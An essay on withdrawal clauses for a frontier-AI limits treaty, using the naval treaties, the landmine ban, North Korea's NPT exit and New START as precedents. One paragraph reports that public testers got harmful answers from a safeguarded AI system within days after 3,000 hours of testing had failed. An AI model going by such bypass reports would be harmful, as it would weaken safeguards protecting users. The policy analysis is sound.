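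If a treaty has no exit clause, a party usually can't leave unless the others consent or the parties meant to allow withdrawal. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also excuses a party if circumstances that were essential to its consent change fundamentally and transform its obligations. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests this rule might apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

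### The Washington naval treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that strained their budgets. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships each navy should scrap. The following February, five countries signed a treaty limiting the tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

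| | Capital ships (tons) | Share of US limit | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

*The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) reports that the three largest navies agreed to scrap or cancel 66 capital ships. They had six months to disable most of the condemned ships and 18 months to finish scrapping them. With a few exceptions, nobody could start building a new capital ship for ten years. The treaty did not provide for inspectors, but countries had to tell each other the dimensions of new ships.

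Japan's admirals wanted a fleet with 70% of the American tonnage because they doubted 60% was enough to win the Pacific battle both navies were planning for. Japan accepted 60% after the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands, so an attacking American fleet would have no well-defended ports nearby. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also believed Japan would lose an unrestricted arms race.

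### From battleships to cruisers

The treaty limited other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but set no limit on how many a country could build. Navies began building cruisers up to the maximum size. At Geneva in 1927, countries tried to limit the numbers too, but failed. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, says that Britain insisted on having the most cruisers, while Japan wanted a better ratio than it had accepted for battleships.

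The financial crash of 1929 made savings more attractive, and the three countries reached a deal in London in 1930. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives the limits it set in tons.

| | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan's share of US limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
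| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

Japan got almost exactly 70% of the American tonnage overall, but only 60% in heavy cruisers, which its admirals considered essential. As a compromise, the United States agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, so Japan would have 72% of the American heavy cruiser tonnage in 1935, when the countries were due to negotiate again. The treaty also extended the pause in building battleships to the end of 1936 and took nine more capital ships out of service. France and Italy did not accept the new limits on smaller ships.

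### Japan's exit

Many Japanese naval officers saw the ratios as a mark of inferior status. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi needed the emperor's help to get the London treaty approved. Soon afterwards a nationalist shot him, and he later died of the wound. The treaty's opponents then drove its supporters out of influential positions in the navy.

Maurer and Maurer add that the threat of American naval building, which had supported the agreement, lost its credibility. Japan's leaders had compromised in the 1920s because they expected the United States to outbuild them if talks failed. The United States could still do so in the 1930s, but many Japanese leaders doubted that a country in economic depression would pay for a large navy.

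On 29 December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. Ambassador Saito wrote that his government wanted to end the ratio system and could not let the treaty continue (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). Secretary of State Hull regretted the decision but accepted that "any nation has the right not to renew a treaty" (*Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, 1934). In a telegram, the State Department similarly distinguished this legal step from Japan's violation of the Nine-Power Treaty, which protected China's territory.

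Japan demanded the same upper limit on its navy as Britain and the United States had. When they refused, it walked out of the London naval conference in January 1936. Under the Washington treaty's rules, one country's notice of withdrawal ended the treaty for all five members, so the limits lapsed at the end of that year.

### Whether the naval treaties failed

Five years later, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless, and Arms Control Wonk (2012) notes that critics of nuclear arms control still cite the treaties as a cause of American unpreparedness. The limit on island bases did weaken the American military position. But the United States also chose to build less than the treaties allowed. In the 1920s, Congress authorised eight large cruisers and initially paid for only two. Even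 after Japan walked out in 1936, President Roosevelt at first held back, hoping to draw it into new talks.

The treaties stopped the competition in battleships for almost 15 years. Between the signing in 1922 and the end of 1936, the three largest navies began only two battleships, both British and both permitted by the treaties. Britain began two more on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits lapsed. Money was short, so some of the cancelled ships might never have been built anyway, and Winston Churchill argued at the time that economic circumstances restrained navies more than treaties did. But the sudden return to building suggests that the treaties also had some effect.

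By 1941, the limits also mattered less than the negotiators had expected. They had treated battleships as the main measure of naval strength, but aircraft carriers proved decisive in the Pacific. The treaty had even let the United States and Japan convert some hulls due to be scrapped into carriers. Two of these, Japan's *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The treaties saved money and delayed a race but could not prevent a war that Japan's leaders were willing to start. A similar delay in frontier AI could be very valuable if researchers used it to make the technology safer.

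### The landmine ban

The 1997 convention against anti-personnel landmines grew to more than 160 members, although the most powerful countries, the United States, Russia and China, never joined. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it, and it took effect in March 1999. Its members gave up the mines completely and destroyed more than 55 million from their stockpiles.

No country left the Mine Ban Treaty in its first 25 years. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawing. They said the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and their forces needed more freedom in how they defended their territory. Finland announced in April that it planned to withdraw too. Its prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said the country faced no immediate military threat but had to prepare for a more dangerous Europe.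 The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February.

Finland and Poland joined the landmine ban in 2012, even though Russia had stayed out of it since 1997. Both governments decided to leave after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines there on a vast scale. Countries can therefore stay in an agreement for years while an outsider remains unrestrained, then leave when they begin to fear an attack.

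But the five countries withdrew only partly because Russia was free to use mines. They wanted mines that could slow an invading army, and they might have wanted them even if Russia had accepted the ban. The growing risk of invasion had made it more dangerous for them to go without mines. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the agreement, so having a neighbour outside the agreement does not always lead a country to withdraw.

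Ukraine could not leave as easily, because under the convention a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations. The convention does not provide for suspension, and other parties objected. A rule meant to keep countries bound during a war may therefore lead them to break the agreement instead of leaving it.

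Most members of the Mine Ban Treaty have stayed, perhaps because Finnish mines pose little threat to countries in Africa or Latin America. But if the United States or China left an agreement on frontier AI, the other would lose most of its reason to stay.

### How North Korea left with its technology

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, after the Soviet Union promised it power reactors. It was already building a small reactor at Yongbyon, based on a published British design. While a party to the treaty, it started the reactor, extracted plutonium from the fuel and later obtained centrifuge technology from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network. It also delayed the required inspections until 1992.

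Inspectors then found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. When they asked to see two more sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would withdraw, but it suspended the decision one day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze the reactor in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, which were never finished. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium.

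In January 2003, North Korea again announced that it was withdrawing from the treaty. It claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had used up the rest of the three-month notice period in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Finke notes that many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal, and that the United States still considers North Korea in violation of the treaty.

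Little of this technology came from the civilian help that the treaty promises its members. But North Korea advanced for years while other governments tried to bring it into compliance, and no rule required it to give up its reactor or plutonium when it left. A country that received advanced chips as a reward for joining an AI agreement could similarly leave and keep them.

### The end of New START

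New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. The Covid pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two countries used in 2021. It expired in February 2026, although neither country had withdrawn.

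*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August. Russia offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Moscow says it received no reply (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

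No treaty had replaced New START when leaders gathered in Shenzhen in November. President Trump wants the next one to include China, which is expanding its arsenal. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that Beijing considers this too early because it has far fewer weapons. Russia wants British and French weapons taken into account. A limit between two countries is harder to renew when each worries about the other's allies or a third power.

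### Notice periods and lasting duties

A notice period gives the remaining parties time to prepare before a country leaves, but it can also delay members' response to an outsider. In Finke's main example, a country outside an AI agreement obtains enough chips to train at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice. If members had to give a year's notice, the outsider could train systems for eight months before they were free to respond.

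Four months' notice is short if the departing country is a leading developer. It could prepare its data centres and staff before giving notice, then start forbidden training on the day its withdrawal took effect. Inspectors would have to stay until that day, and the other members would need a programme they could restart quickly.

Some duties can continue after a party leaves. In 2009 the UN Security Council affirmed that a country remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back nuclear material and equipment. Neither measure is easy to enforce against a country that already has a bomb. The 1930 London treaty's rules protecting merchant crews from submarines had no expiry date, but the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

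Technology could make such duties easier to enforce. Finke cites proposals for members to hold digital keys to each other's AI chips, so that a country's chips would stop training if the others withheld their keys. A country that left the agreement would then keep its chips but could not use them freely. But governments may refuse to let rivals switch off equipment that their own economies depend on.

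### Reviews and adjustable limits

A fixed limit can become looser or stricter as technology changes. The Washington treaty called for a conference after eight years to consider scientific and technical developments. The London treaty added a clause that let a party build more ships if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened its security. The other parties could then increase their fleets in proportion.

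The United States, Britain and France signed another naval treaty in 1936, after Japan walked out. In 1938, when Japan refused to say how large its new battleships were, they used a similar clause to raise the maximum size from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. This kept the members from falling behind and left some limits in place. Such a clause is riskier for frontier AI, because a member that raises its limit to keep up with an outsider also adds to the shared danger.

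An AI agreement would need to tighten its limits more often than loosen them. If the number of calculations needed to reach a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, then in five years a training run of 10²⁴ calculations would match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. Scher and colleagues would therefore let members change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. They want changes to require approval from only a few countries, so that the agreement can respond quickly.

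Parties to the Montreal Protocol can change some of its limits quickly. A two-thirds majority can speed up cuts in chemicals that the treaty already covers, and the decision also binds countries that voted against it. A similar rule could keep an AI limit up to date, but countries that are repeatedly outvoted might come to resent it, as Japan resented its warship ratio under the Washington Naval Treaty.

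### When an AI agreement should end

Few treaties define success. Finke surveyed agreements on weapons and the environment and found none with criteria for declaring the whole treaty finished. He considers several conditions for relaxing an AI limit and judges them partly by how well they reflect the danger and how easily governments could verify them.

| Condition | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Main weakness |
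| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every party consents | Medium | High | The limits may outlast the danger |
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | The danger may remain |
| Safety research and society are ready | High | Medium | Experts and governments may disagree about what is enough |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Someone could stage an incident to keep the limits |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | A country whose participation is required could hold out |

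The rating for an absence of incidents seems generous. Finke himself doubts that safe use of today's restricted systems would show that more powerful ones were safe.

Safety tests can also give false confidence. In one experiment, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none got it to answer all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

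Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

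This would let governments start before they agreed on what makes AI safe, but a party that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension, without having to justify a withdrawal. Finke suggests that a subset of the parties could approve the conditions instead. The parties could also keep the limits in force until they agreed to relax them, although dissatisfied members would then be more likely to withdraw.

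Developers could also use the five years to prepare for the end of the limits. If computing capacity kept doubling every six months, as Gan assumes in his model of a pause, it would be about a thousand times larger by then, and the race that followed could be much faster than the one the agreement had stopped. A time limit is safer if the agreement also restricts growth in computing capacity. That restriction would also keep the response window from shrinking.

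### Whether easy exit invites departure

One objection to exit clauses is that they let a party leave as soon as restraint becomes inconvenient. The reply is that many countries would refuse to join an agreement they could never leave. Suppose membership is worth 3 to a country in normal conditions, but there is a 20% chance that an outsider becomes so threatening that staying would cost it 20. If it can't leave, it can expect

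0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 20 = −1.6,

so it stays out. If it can leave in an emergency and get 0 instead, it can expect 2.4, so it joins.

Without a penalty for leaving, the country would leave even when there is no emergency if it could get 4 by doing so. A penalty of 2, such as losing access to the members' chips, reduces the 4 to 2, so the country stays in normal conditions. In an emergency, it would still leave, accepting the penalty of 2 to avoid a loss of 20. Membership with this penalty is worth 2.0 on average, so the country still joins. Any penalty between 1 and 12 would work in this example.

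But a government that expects military dominance might value leaving at 40, and the penalty for leaving would then have to exceed 37, like the trade penalty in the earlier example. A penalty that large would deter the government from leaving even in an emergency, so it would refuse to join.

Past agreements suggest that an exit clause does not by itself cause many departures. Finke finds that no country has used the exit clause in the Biological Weapons Convention or the Montreal Protocol, and that only North Korea has used the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when compliance became expensive, and some countries left the landmine ban when they feared war.

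Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, citing the Washington treaty's relative success and disputes over withdrawals from other treaties. But the Washington treaty did let countries leave, with two years' notice and no earlier than the end of 1936. Japan's admirals resented their ratio from the start, yet Japan did not end the treaty before that date. A fixed minimum term could give an AI agreement similar stability, but it would also keep members bound if an outsider began to overtake them.
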